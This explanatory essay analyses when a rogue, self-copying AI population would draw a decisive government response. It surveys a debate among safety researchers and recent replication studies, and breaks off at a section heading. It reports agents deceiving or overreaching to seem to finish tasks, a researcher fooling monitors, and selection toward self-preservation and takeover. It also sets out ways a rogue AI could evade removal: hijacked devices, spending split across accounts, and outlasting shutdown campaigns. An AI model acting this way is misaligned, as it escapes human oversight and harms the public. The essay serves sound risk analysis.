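# Which actions by a rogue AI would provoke a decisive government response

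## Rogue AI populations and what counts as a decisive response

A rogue AI is a running artificial intelligence system that no person or organisation can direct or switch off. If it can copy itself, it may grow into a rogue population, meaning many running copies of one or more rogue AIs, whether or not they coordinate. AI safety researchers have discussed this possibility for years. It reached the general news in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped the closed environments where developers were running them.

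How far a rogue AI population could spread depends partly on how governments respond. States have police forces, intelligence agencies, and legal power over the banks, cloud companies and network operators whose services a self-copying AI might need, but they do not use these powers at full strength against every threat. They handle nearly all online fraud, theft and extortion through routine policing, despite enormous losses, while a few attacks, such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network in 2021, have drawn in heads of state. The question is whether a rogue AI's actions would draw routine policing or a decisive response, and how many copies could be running before a government moved against them.

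### What makes an AI rogue

Whether an AI is rogue depends on whether anyone can control it, not on how much harm it does. A language model that a criminal uses to write fraudulent emails is not rogue, because investigators can look for the criminal, and an arrest ends the fraud. An agent that exceeds its instructions on its developer's own computers is not rogue either, because the developer can stop it once somebody notices. Most of what newspapers called rogue AI in 2026 was of this second kind. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment as things AI agents have already done, with the breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face as the main example. It lists full escape and infiltration of an organisation from the inside as still hypothetical.

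Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. This is a fair complaint about the 2026 incidents, but it has less force against a definition that attributes no intentions to the system and depends only on whether anyone holds a working control over it, such as the login to the account it runs on. Police who seize a rogue AI's computers one by one do not hold such a control, though they may eventually remove every copy. The definition therefore leaves open whether a government could get rid of a rogue AI.

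A criminal who releases a self-copying AI and then loses the means to recall it has created a rogue AI, even if that was not the plan. Officials may find it hard to tell a rogue AI from a human criminal from outside, since a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a program took it. Security specialists use the term "attribution" for finding out who or what carried out an attack.

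Official definitions of "loss of control", the term that most laws and policy papers use, differ a good deal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among other things, a system that operates beyond the scope its developers intended, which would include an agent that merely overstepped its task. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by experts from many countries, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that the loss be irreversible. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition officials will raise false alarms over small events and misread the early signs of large ones. The definition used here sets a strict test for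 loss of control but does not require damage, so an AI that nobody can switch off is rogue even if it only supports itself by translating documents.

### What a self-copying AI needs

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an AI's ability to obtain money and computing power, copy itself, and adjust when people try to stop it. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025, broke the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of wherever their owner keeps them, setting up copies on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. (The weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Without them there is no model to run.)

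A rogue AI that rents computers needs income to keep running. If a machine rents for one dollar an hour, a copy running on it has to bring in 24 dollars a day, through paid work or theft, or the provider will close the account. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, but the machine's owner may notice it.

The largest AI models require specialised chips in data centres, but small ones run on much less. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a nine-billion-parameter model (small by current standards) got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

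A rogue AI needs its model weights to make working copies of itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a rogue copy of such a model requires no theft. The weights of closed models are kept inside company networks. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to them, according to the 80,000 Hours video essay *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

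A rogue AI's ability to adapt could help it avoid shutdown. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without human input, have existed since the 1980s, but an ordinary worm can do only what its author programmed it to do. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own, and that a population spread across household gadgets would have no central point to shut off. They also expect such a population to grow slowly, taking days to double.

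Even a slowly growing population can become large within months. If the number of copies doubles every *d* days, one copy becomes 2^(*t*/*d*) copies after *t* days. With a doubling time of three days, that is about a thousand copies in a month and 100,000 in seven weeks. With a doubling time of seven days, reaching 100,000 takes nearly four months. These figures assume that nobody removes any copies and that suitable machines do not run out. To shrink the population, people would have to remove more than about a fifth of the copies each day if the doubling time is three days, or a little under a tenth if it is seven. Device owners and security companies might manage that without government involvement, or they might fall far short.

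### Where capabilities stand in late 2026

When Black and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench's 86 tasks, they found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component steps and were improving quickly. About a year later, Landymore reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the research group Palisade Research had found that models could copy themselves onto other machines with no human help. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent received a single instruction to break into a target server and set up a full copy of its model there, and a run counted as complete when the new copy answered requests. Because the agents were following the researchers' instructions, the result is evidence of what models can do, but not much evidence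 of what they would do unasked.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied a different setting, the companies that build them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is a weaker condition than being a rogue AI, since a company that discovers such a deployment on its own machines can usually end it. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high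 priority.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Extra computing power helps with that, which is enough of a motive for an agent to take some. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein also thought that a real model attempting anything substantial would get caught within days, or weeks at most. When Rein drew up 32 strategies, half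 of them good and half bad, Anthropic's best internal models could barely do better than chance at telling the good from the bad. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

That last result counts against the idea that rogue AIs could pay their own way, at least with the models of early 2026. But these findings are likely to go out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and planned to repeat the exercise later in the year.

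The October study by Zhou and Freeman is more recent and concerns a route that does not depend on earning anything. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already carry out many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and others stronger than it completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach the same level by the end of 2026, with small self-copying systems possible soon after. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), reported that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from the tests. The results therefore show that a model can complete the sequence, but not how often it would succeed against devices with their defences in place.

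Nobody has publicly identified a rogue AI in the strict sense. Anthropic had not seen a fully uncontrolled self-copying program as of October, according to a Chinese news site's account of the same study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026). Events have moved more slowly than in at least one forecast, the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 running copies by November, 70% of them occupied with making money. Still, the lack of sightings is weak evidence if detection is poor, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

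### Four grades of government response

Governments can respond to an online threat with anything from a police report to an internet blackout. Four grades of response are enough to sort the cases.

| Grade | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine policing | Investigates offences one at a time under ordinary powers | Police record an online fraud while the victim's bank tries to recover the money |
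| 2. Targeted campaign | Sets several agencies to breaking up one group | In February 2024 British, American and other police forces seized servers belonging to LockBit, a group that extorted money with ransomware (software that locks or steals data) |
| 3. National emergency measures | Invokes exceptional powers at the level of political leaders | In May 2022 Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after ransomware attacks on government bodies |
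| 4. Measures that harm whole networks or economies | Cuts off services on which uninvolved people also depend | In January 2011 Egypt's government took almost the entire country offline for several days to stop protests |

Here, a decisive response means a targeted campaign or anything heavier. In such a response, a government goes beyond ordinary policing to try to end a threat, or to cut off its money, computers or network access, and accepts real drawbacks in doing so. Even a targeted campaign takes investigators away from other cases and may expose intelligence sources. The response threshold is the point at which an event moves a government from routine handling to a decisive response.

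"Decisive" describes what a government tries to do and what it is willing to give up to do it, whether or not it succeeds. LockBit, for example, had a new website running within a week of the seizure. A government could likewise launch a serious campaign against a rogue population and fail to remove it. When people disagree about rogue AI, often one is arguing about whether governments would try and the other about whether they would succeed.

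### Damage and salience

Governments do not necessarily respond in proportion to damage, although some official thresholds are based on it. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and persistence, and use an economic threshold from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment to separate minor "deviations" from events of national importance. But such a threshold applies to individual events, and much of the harm from cybercrime consists of millions of separate losses, most of them too small to interest anyone but the victim. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year and still describes it as largely manageable.

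The total does not measure salience, which is how visible and pressing an event is to the public and to political leaders. Fuel queues and a closed hospital are salient, while a year of card fraud mostly is not, even when it costs more.

For rogue AI, this raises the questions of which acts would push a government over the response threshold, and how large a population could become before any of its copies committed such an act. Size alone may not provoke a decisive response. Suppose 100,000 copies each ran on a machine that cost one dollar an hour, and they stole all the money to pay for it. The thefts would total roughly $880 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of a trillion dollars, so the damage could be too small to make the population stand out.

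Salience might instead make a decisive response more likely. A $500 theft by a person is routine cybercrime, but officials and voters may see the same theft differently once they learn that the thief was one of 100,000 AIs that nobody can switch off.

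## The case that a growing rogue population would be suppressed

Some AI safety researchers think a rogue population would never get large enough to matter, because people would find it and shut it down as it grew. The best-known version of this view comes from a 2024 online debate. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that an AI able to fund itself and adapt to shutdown attempts would be past the point of no return, like an endemic virus. The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed, calling autonomous replication and adaptation "just not a very compelling threat model".

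Ngo expected rogue AIs to live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off efforts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improved their own AIs, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police and anyone else who might take an interest. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could do all of this, and limited the claim to AIs of roughly human or slightly higher ability. Ngo worried more about the millions of AIs that people would deploy on purpose, some of them for sensitive work such as AI research.

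The strongest version of the argument is that a rogue population has to grow to become dangerous, and that growth exposes it. A small population is easy to overlook, but it has little money or computing power and can do only limited harm.

| Premise | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Rogue AIs live under constant pressure | Governments, companies or device owners wanting to remove them |
| Heavy spending gives them away | Scale, and investigators connecting the spending |
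| More labour makes them easier to find | Scale |
| Police can treat them as criminals | The AI breaking the law |
| Companies can cut off their computers and money | The AI being a paying customer that companies are willing to lose |
| They fall behind the laboratories | Laboratories continuing to advance |
| A world able to pause AI development could throttle them | Governments wanting to act, and having tools that reach small groups of computers |

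### Pressure from ordinary security work

Some of the pressure Ngo described already exists, whether or not anyone believes in rogue AI. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding security flaws at least as soon as attackers do, and fixing them. An AI running on hijacked computers would lose some of them whenever the owners installed an update, even if the owners never learned it was there. METR's finding that the models of early 2026 were poor at stealth also supports Ngo.

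But owners and security companies mostly protect their own machines and customers, and have less reason to chase an intruder onto somebody else's machines. Security updates would put no pressure on an AI that breaks into nothing and pays its bills. Suppressing it would require somebody to object to its existence, and several people in the debate doubted that governments would. Nobody has yet identified a fully escaped AI, so neither expectation can be tested against a real case.

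### Spending and labour

Ngo wrote that rogue AIs using millions of dollars' worth of computing would in effect be large criminal organisations, which people could detect and suppress in many ways. How soon a population reaches that size depends on how much computing each copy needs. Suppose a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, rents for one dollar an hour. Each copy of a small model that needs only one GPU would then cost $8,760 a year to run, and about 114 copies would cost a million dollars a year.

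Running a single copy of a very large model could cost more than a million dollars a year. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher who took part in the debate, considered a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 machines with eight GPUs each. At a dollar an hour each, those 160 GPUs would cost $1.4 million a year, although one copy could do the work of many agents at once. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the best open models at about one terabyte. If cost is proportional to size, running seven copies of a one-terabyte model would cost about a million dollars a year.

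A million dollars is not much for a cloud customer to spend, though, and plenty of start-ups spend more without attracting police attention. The comparison with a criminal organisation works only if investigators can see that the spending is connected. 100,000 copies renting through a single account would be an enormous customer, but they might look like ordinary business if they were spread over 100,000 unconnected accounts. Wijk thought that a population divided into many independent groups could plausibly survive a serious police effort, as some insurgencies and hacker networks have.

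Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that rogue AIs might command more skilled labour than any human organisation ever has. Ngo answered that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

Somebody would almost certainly notice a large rogue population, because each additional copy could make a mistake that exposes it. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per month of making such a mistake, independently of the others. Among 100 copies, the chance that at least one is exposed in a given month is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Among 1,000 copies, it is over 99.99%.

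Finding one copy would not shut down a rogue population unless it led investigators to the others. It might well do so, because copies of the same model are likely to share habits, and investigators could study a captured copy to learn what to look for. However, police often break up human gangs by arresting a member and offering a deal, and they could not count on that working with a program.

### Rogue AIs that break no laws

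If an AI steals money or breaks into computers, the police have an offence to investigate. Ngo conceded that the crimes would be hard to stop, but thought it would be easier to stop the AI from spending the proceeds on computing.

It is harder to argue that governments would suppress an AI that earns its money honestly. In a follow-up discussion of Ngo's comment, one participant thought the authorities could easily take down an AI that hacked or traded on inside information, and would have to act against anything resembling a threat to US national security. This left open the case of an AI that behaved like "a perfectly honest company". Another participant cited a law review article for the claim that an American limited liability company can operate without human involvement. If so, an AI might rent computers through its own company without committing an offence.

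Even then a court might have grounds to step in. If the model had escaped from a laboratory, its developer could try to recover it as stolen property, though not if the developer had already published the weights for anyone to use. One participant suggested seizing the servers through a copyright claim over the model's training material, but said a legal expert would have to judge whether this could work.

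A rogue AI may struggle to earn money honestly, however. Another commenter on Segerie's post argued that companies would run similar agents under human management, and that competition among them would push the price of AI work down to the cost of the computing behind it. A rogue AI selling the same work would then earn just enough to keep running, with nothing left to pay for new copies. In METR's test, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to make money and earned nothing, which is consistent with this argument, though the result shows a lack of ability more than a lack of opportunity.

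The price of AI work matters much less to an AI that steals money or computers. So if competition did keep rogue AIs from earning money legally, the ones that kept growing would mostly be those committing crimes. That helps Ngo's argument, since the police would at least have a reason to look for them.

### Private gatekeepers

Companies can drop a customer without proving any offence. A rogue AI that rents its computers needs a cloud provider to host it and usually a bank, card network or payment processor to handle its money. Any of these companies could close the AI's account under its terms of service. If they did so routinely, they might suppress a rogue population even if no government came close to responding decisively.

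The follow-up discussion considered an escaped model known to be running on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. One participant argued that Amazon could shut the model down whenever it liked, and would have good reason to if the publicity was bad or other companies complained. Payment companies have even wider reach, because nearly every online business depends on them. The same participant pointed out that app stores and many websites had removed sexual content because payment processors did not want to be seen supporting it. On this view, persuading Visa and Mastercard would be enough, and other companies would follow.

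That precedent also exposes a weakness, because the payment processors were worried about their reputations and so were responding to salience, much as a government might. Companies may act sooner than governments, since they lose little by closing an account, but they still need a reason. Another participant expected AWS staff to take very seriously a report that somebody was using their machines without paying, but to take less seriously a report that a paying customer was an escaped AI.

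Companies also have to know who their customers are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed passing identity checks among the few parts of replication that models could not yet manage, along with setting up lasting copies and getting past realistic security. That assessment dates from August 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. Models' trouble with identity checks also matters only where companies require them. One person in the 2024 debate reported renting three eight-GPU machines the week before without any identity check. Another commenter thought that requiring all providers to check identities was quite feasible and would considerably slow a rogue AI's first steps. Segerie doubted that such checks would be enough to eliminate rogue AIs. Wijk worried that some countries would keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent put off by strict controls elsewhere.

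Gatekeepers have the least power over copies on hijacked machines, because there is no account to close. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points to a lack of authority, since each organisation governs its own agents and no party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems a self-sustaining population occupies.

Still, gatekeepers control the machines that matter most for running powerful models. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. If the companies that own those chips turned rogue AIs away and kept them from breaking in, much of the remaining population would be on household devices and other weak hardware. Zhou and Freeman's experiments suggest that small models could run there. Private action might therefore keep rogue AIs weak without eliminating them, and a population of weak copies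 could still grow on hijacked devices.

### Falling behind the laboratories

Ngo's comparison of rogue AIs with the laboratories is more about how much the AIs would matter than whether they would survive. An AI does not have to match the best models to stay on a badly defended computer. The comparison is relevant to suppression because the defenders would have stronger models than the rogue AIs and more computing power to run them.

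Rogue AIs might narrow their gap with the laboratories without doing any research. One commenter suggested that an AI good at hacking could steal the laboratories' progress. If developers kept releasing open-weight models, a rogue AI could instead switch to each new release, and it would trail the laboratories by about as much as the open models did. But an AI that cared about preserving its own goals might hesitate to replace itself with a different model, and it might not have the computers to run larger ones.

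Greenblatt worried most that the laboratories might stop advancing. If governments decided advanced AI was too dangerous and slowed its development, rogue AIs could keep advancing and overtake the laboratories.

### Pausing laboratories and throttling rogue AIs

Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue AIs. In Ngo's analogy, the United States and China each fear that the other will be first to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea's weapons programme might also be a problem, but a much smaller one. If the two powers had the political will to settle their own race, China could put pressure on North Korea.

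Greenblatt thought that cutting off rogue AIs completely might be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories. Laboratories need human employees, which makes their projects easier to track, and a shortage of skilled labour limits what they can do. Rogue AIs competent at AI research would have neither problem. Greenblatt guessed that a serious attempt at a slowdown would be about 20% less likely to work with quite powerful AIs at large. Even so, Greenblatt put the chance that Ngo was right at around 60%, which was too low to feel "totally fine" about.

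Barnett's paper, published two years later, gives Greenblatt's side a more concrete basis. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the development of more advanced AI. The paper describes a pause that would ban training above a set amount of computing and move all groups of AI chips above a certain size into data centres that inspectors could monitor. People could still run existing models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, so a rogue AI on a handful of GPUs might escape inspection even if the pause worked as planned. To reach it, governments would also have to find and monitor small groups of chips, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. Barnett considers the release of autonomous AI models almost impossible to reverse.

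Political will alone would therefore not be enough, but a pause would supply some of the tools. Under Barnett's plan, newly made AI chips would go only to monitored data centres, so rogue AIs outside them would have to rely on older chips that nobody had found. Wijk doubted that the world could remove every rogue AI of about human ability, but expected that it could cut them off from most of the GPU supply and that their position would worsen as controls on new chips tightened.

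Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between throttling a rogue population and eliminating it. Ngo claimed only that governments could throttle rogue AIs, while Greenblatt doubted that governments could cut them off fully. Both could be right, in which case a pause would leave a small rogue population running.

How much that would matter depends on what the survivors could do with a few chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 GPUs to train today, an equally capable one would take about 41 GPUs five years from now at the slowest rate, assuming training runs of the same length. At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than three GPUs two years from now. A pause that also restricted research should slow this progress among human researchers, but rogue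 AIs that could do the research themselves could ignore the restrictions.

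## The case that governments would tolerate rogue AIs or fail to remove them

In the 2024 debate, some participants doubted Ngo's case because they thought governments might see too little reason to act against rogue AIs, while others thought a serious effort might fail. A frightening attack could quickly persuade reluctant officials to act, but it would not help them remove copies of the AI from computers they cannot reach.

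Someone can think a crackdown is very likely and still expect the rogue population to survive. If there is an 80% chance that governments seriously try to remove the population, and a 50% chance that such an attempt works, the chance of removal is only 40%.

### Why governments might not try

Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, asked Ngo why rogue AIs should expect to be hunted at all. In *All of Aaron_Scher's Comments + Replies*, Scher found it plausible that humanity would be cautious enough about AI autonomy to hunt down and shut off every autonomous AI. Scher put the chance of this at around 60% and thought the arguments could not justify going much above 70%.

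Hunting down every rogue AI goes further than a decisive response requires. A government that broke up one group of rogue AIs and ignored the rest would still have responded decisively. So the chance of at least one decisive response could be well above 60%, even if Scher was right.

Scher gave several reasons to doubt that governments would remove rogue AIs. Scher knew of no law in any country that forbade an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeyed the law. The problem is also global, so dealing with it properly would take either the cooperation of dozens of countries or cyberattacks on computers in countries that refused. States have occasionally gone that far, and Scher cited the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but did not think it obvious that autonomous AIs would seem threatening enough to justify anything similar. There is also a free-rider problem,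 since a country that pays to find and remove the AIs gets only part of the benefit.

Scher also doubted that the public would care. Scher thought few people would stop using Facebook if credible evidence emerged that Mark Zuckerberg was a robot. Many already think badly of the men who run technology companies and use their products anyway. Scher imagined autonomous AIs operating like small businesses, while sceptics online demanded evidence that they were dangerous and pointed out that small businesses do not cause catastrophes. Scher did not expect theoretical arguments, in the absence of serious harm, to persuade enough voters and officials to take drastic action.

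Segerie thought governments would react to some rogue AIs but not others. They would clearly act against something like ChaosGPT, a 2023 program instructed to destroy humanity. But most AI development is beneficial, and rules strict enough to stop rogue AIs would also get in the way of useful ones. Segerie expected governments to need a big warning first, and was not sure one would come before the catastrophe.

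Another participant, considering how to brief policymakers, imagined them dismissing the news that an AI could copy itself, since people copy files all the time. This participant thought national security officials were more willing to worry about a threat before the evidence was clear. If so, the response might depend on which part of a government heard about the rogue AI first.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on that July's AI escape, complains that a prominent faction still dismissed the escape as merely a set of engineering failures. This is close to the reaction Scher predicted. But several politicians proposed strict new laws within months. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, Senator Bernie Sanders's office justified one of these proposals by citing AI systems that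 had escaped their controls or entered outside systems without permission. Those systems belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, however, so politicians had well-known companies to regulate. A rogue AI with no company behind it might be harder to turn into a political cause.

### Whether the law has changed since 2024

Scher's legal point still seems to hold in the United States and Britain. The main proposals of 2026 would restrict the people and companies that build powerful AI, but would do little about an AI that none of them still controls.

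| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned US bill) | Ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Rogue AIs that do not improve themselves |
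| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | Ban the development of AI far more capable than people | Rogue AIs of roughly human ability |

The first of these comes closest to a power over rogue AI. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes it as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But as the German broadcaster DW explained, the order would go to a private company, which would then disable the system. This could work on an agent still running in the company's own data centre. If copies were running elsewhere, the company might have no more control over them than the government did.

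The other two American proposals rely on punishing people. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill on self-improving AI would add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Sanders introduced the superintelligence ban with Representative Greg Casar (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years and the forced dissolution of companies, MeriTalk reported. Penalties like these may discourage people from creating a rogue AI, but they cannot deter one that is already running. The Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, which might ease Scher's worry about borders if other countries joined.

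In Britain, a private member's bill targets superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a speech in which the MP Alex Sobel compared such an AI to "a rogue power" that sat in the country's own data centres and answered to nobody. This is close to a description of rogue AI, but Sobel was talking about superintelligence, and most of the 2024 debate concerned much weaker systems. California has moved more cautiously, with Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asking experts to consider a kill switch but not yet requiring one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

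Lawyers also disagree about how to treat an AI when no person answers for what it does. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) argues that existing law leaves "responsibility gaps" when nobody can satisfactorily attribute an AI's actions to its developer, operator or user, and proposes limited legal personhood as a remedy. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would instead deny AI systems any form of personhood. Neither approach settles whether a rogue AI may keep running, since an AI denied personhood could still occupy a computer, and granting it personhood might give it some legal protection against being switched off.

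A law against rogue AIs may matter less than Scher's argument implies, because theft and hacking are already crimes. The lack of such a law matters most for an AI that pays its bills and harms nobody, and governments have the least reason to act against that kind of AI.

### Why governments might try and fail

In a reply to Ngo that appears in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Wijk defended the claim that rogue AIs of about human ability might be hard to shut down fully, "even if the world made a concerted effort to do so".

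Wijk argued that a great many chips that can run AI models are already spread around the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and that no authority tracks them. Wijk thought that keeping rogue AIs off all of them would take vastly more effort than anything governments do today. Even if the United States and its allies began confiscating or buying up chips, the countries with looser rules that worried Wijk might not. Wijk also pointed out that insurgencies and hacker networks have often survived enormous efforts to eliminate them.

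The comparison with insurgencies is imperfect. Insurgents often survive because local people shelter them and young people join them, and a rogue AI might find few human supporters. But an insurgency may need years to replace the skills of an experienced member who is killed or arrested, whereas a rogue AI can replace a lost copy with an identical one as long as it has another computer to run on. Many insurgencies have lasted for decades without coming close to taking power, so the comparison supports Wijk's claim about survival but is not evidence that a rogue AI would win.

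Copying also makes it risky for a government to end a removal campaign early. Suppose the campaign halves a population of 100,000 copies every week. It would take ten weeks to get down to about 100 copies and nearly seven more to reach the last one, even if the remaining copies were no harder to find than the others. If officials stopped at 100 copies and the survivors doubled every week, the population would be back to 100,000 in ten weeks. A government would therefore have to keep paying for the campaign after the threat had largely disappeared from view, when it might be getting the least attention.

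Wijk did not expect rogue AIs to obtain as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-resourced legitimate organisation. Wijk also did not claim that an AI able to survive could take over or even do significant damage, which would probably require further abilities, many more resources, or a position in key parts of the military. Finally, Wijk declined to defend the idea that safety work should have as a main focus the risk of fairly dumb AIs causing a massive disaster by copying themselves.

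A small share of the world's chips could support many copies of a rogue AI. Suppose there were 20 million suitable chips and rogue AIs kept one in every thousand. Those 20,000 chips could run 20,000 copies of a small model that needs one chip per copy, but only 125 copies of the very large model in Wijk's example, which needs 160. So governments could restrict rogue AIs severely, as Wijk expected, and still face either a large number of weak models or a small number of strong ones.

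The argument also applies only to AIs with the skills to withstand a serious search. Wijk thought nothing on the list required superhuman ability, although many parts were challenging. Tests showing that a model could not manage the security work involved would be a fairly strong argument that it posed little threat as an independent rogue. METR found that the models of early 2026 were poor at stealth, which suggests they would have struggled. Greenblatt added that a model too weak to survive outside could still cause serious problems inside a laboratory that gave it wide powers, and Wijk agreed.

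### Whether survival is a point of no return

Segerie went further than Wijk, calling a self-funding, fully adaptive AI a point of no return. Once a capable model leaked or its developer published it, people would share too many copies for anyone to delete them all. Shutting down the internet would not solve this, because the world's supply chains depend on it and cities would eventually starve. Even after a shutdown, one surviving copy would be enough for the AI population to spread again once the network returned.

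Segerie did not say this about every rogue AI. Early ones would probably be "very dumb", and people could stop them if they disrupted society too much, though Segerie wondered whether governments would manage any better than they had with Covid. Nor did Segerie necessarily expect the first fully adaptive AIs to kill everyone. The concern was what would happen afterwards. Copies that resisted removal would outlast copies that did not, so over time the population would become more capable and more inclined to preserve itself, and selection would eventually push it towards a takeover. Segerie put the chance that full adaptation would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%. (Scher's 60% is the chance of a worldwide hunt, and Greenblatt's is the chance that Ngo was broadly right, so the three figures do not support one another.)

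Ngo called this "a weak central point". Segerie had said that a population of AIs that people could not remove might be merely "pretty annoying", with some deaths, and Ngo considered that incredibly small next to the benefits of AI. Ngo did not think the possibility of a larger problem after an indefinite number of years justified saying that humanity was approaching a point of no return or was "screwed" without a treaty.

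Segerie accepted that this language was "a bit too much" but still thought it fair to speak of no return, because such an AI might be very hard to stop. Segerie also agreed with Ngo that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but said rogue AIs would not have to rely on evolution. They could benefit from the work of open-source developers, who would, for their own reasons, keep making models smaller and easier to run.

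This reply helps Segerie's case, because it is doubtful that selection alone would make the AIs more capable. Selection needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a model have none in their weights. Some copies would have to alter themselves or adopt newer models before the fittest could spread. Human developers could supply the newer models, but the defenders could use them too. Segerie's argument supports the claim that some populations would be impossible to remove much better than the claim that they would end in a takeover.

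Segerie's original essay left out important questions, including whether people would react before the point of no return and whether worldwide coordination was even possible. In a reply that appears in *All of Jonathan Claybrough's Comments + Replies*, Segerie wrote that the essay omitted them because Segerie's answers kept changing.

### Where the positions part

One disagreement is over whether governments respond to the amount of harm or the kind. Ngo expected a rogue AI population to attract the police once it was spending millions of dollars, while Scher expected little effort to restrict AIs that were "basically minding their own business". If governments already tolerate very large losses from ordinary cybercrime, a growing rogue population could add to those losses for some time without provoking a decisive response. Ngo is more likely to be right if large criminal operations reliably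 bring a crackdown.

A government's response also depends on whether officials could tell that they were dealing with an AI. Police can investigate a theft without knowing that the thief is an AI, but they might spend months looking for a human culprit, or close the case after arresting someone who had only helped. If a rogue population's crimes were recorded as thousands of unrelated frauds, the public could hardly be alarmed about rogue AIs.

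The dispute over whether government action would work is mostly about the copies that would remain after governments had curbed the rogue AI population, how long governments would keep looking for them, and how many countries would join in.

Finally, the participants disagreed about whether a quiet population of rogue AIs could ever matter. Ngo expected it to fall further behind the laboratories, while Segerie expected it to become more dangerous with time. If Ngo is right, governments that tolerate a few harmless rogue AIs may be sensibly spending their effort elsewhere. If Segerie is right, the best time to remove rogue AIs is while they do no visible harm, which is also when governments have the least political reason to try.

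## How much cybercrime governments live with, and why

Ngo expected a large criminal operation to bring a crackdown, and Scher doubted it. Nobody can yet test this on rogue AIs, but governments have decades of experience with human cybercriminals. They handle most online fraud, theft and extortion by routine policing. The volume of this steady background cybercrime gives a rough idea of how much a rogue AI population might steal before the amount alone provoked a heavier response.

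### What the figures count

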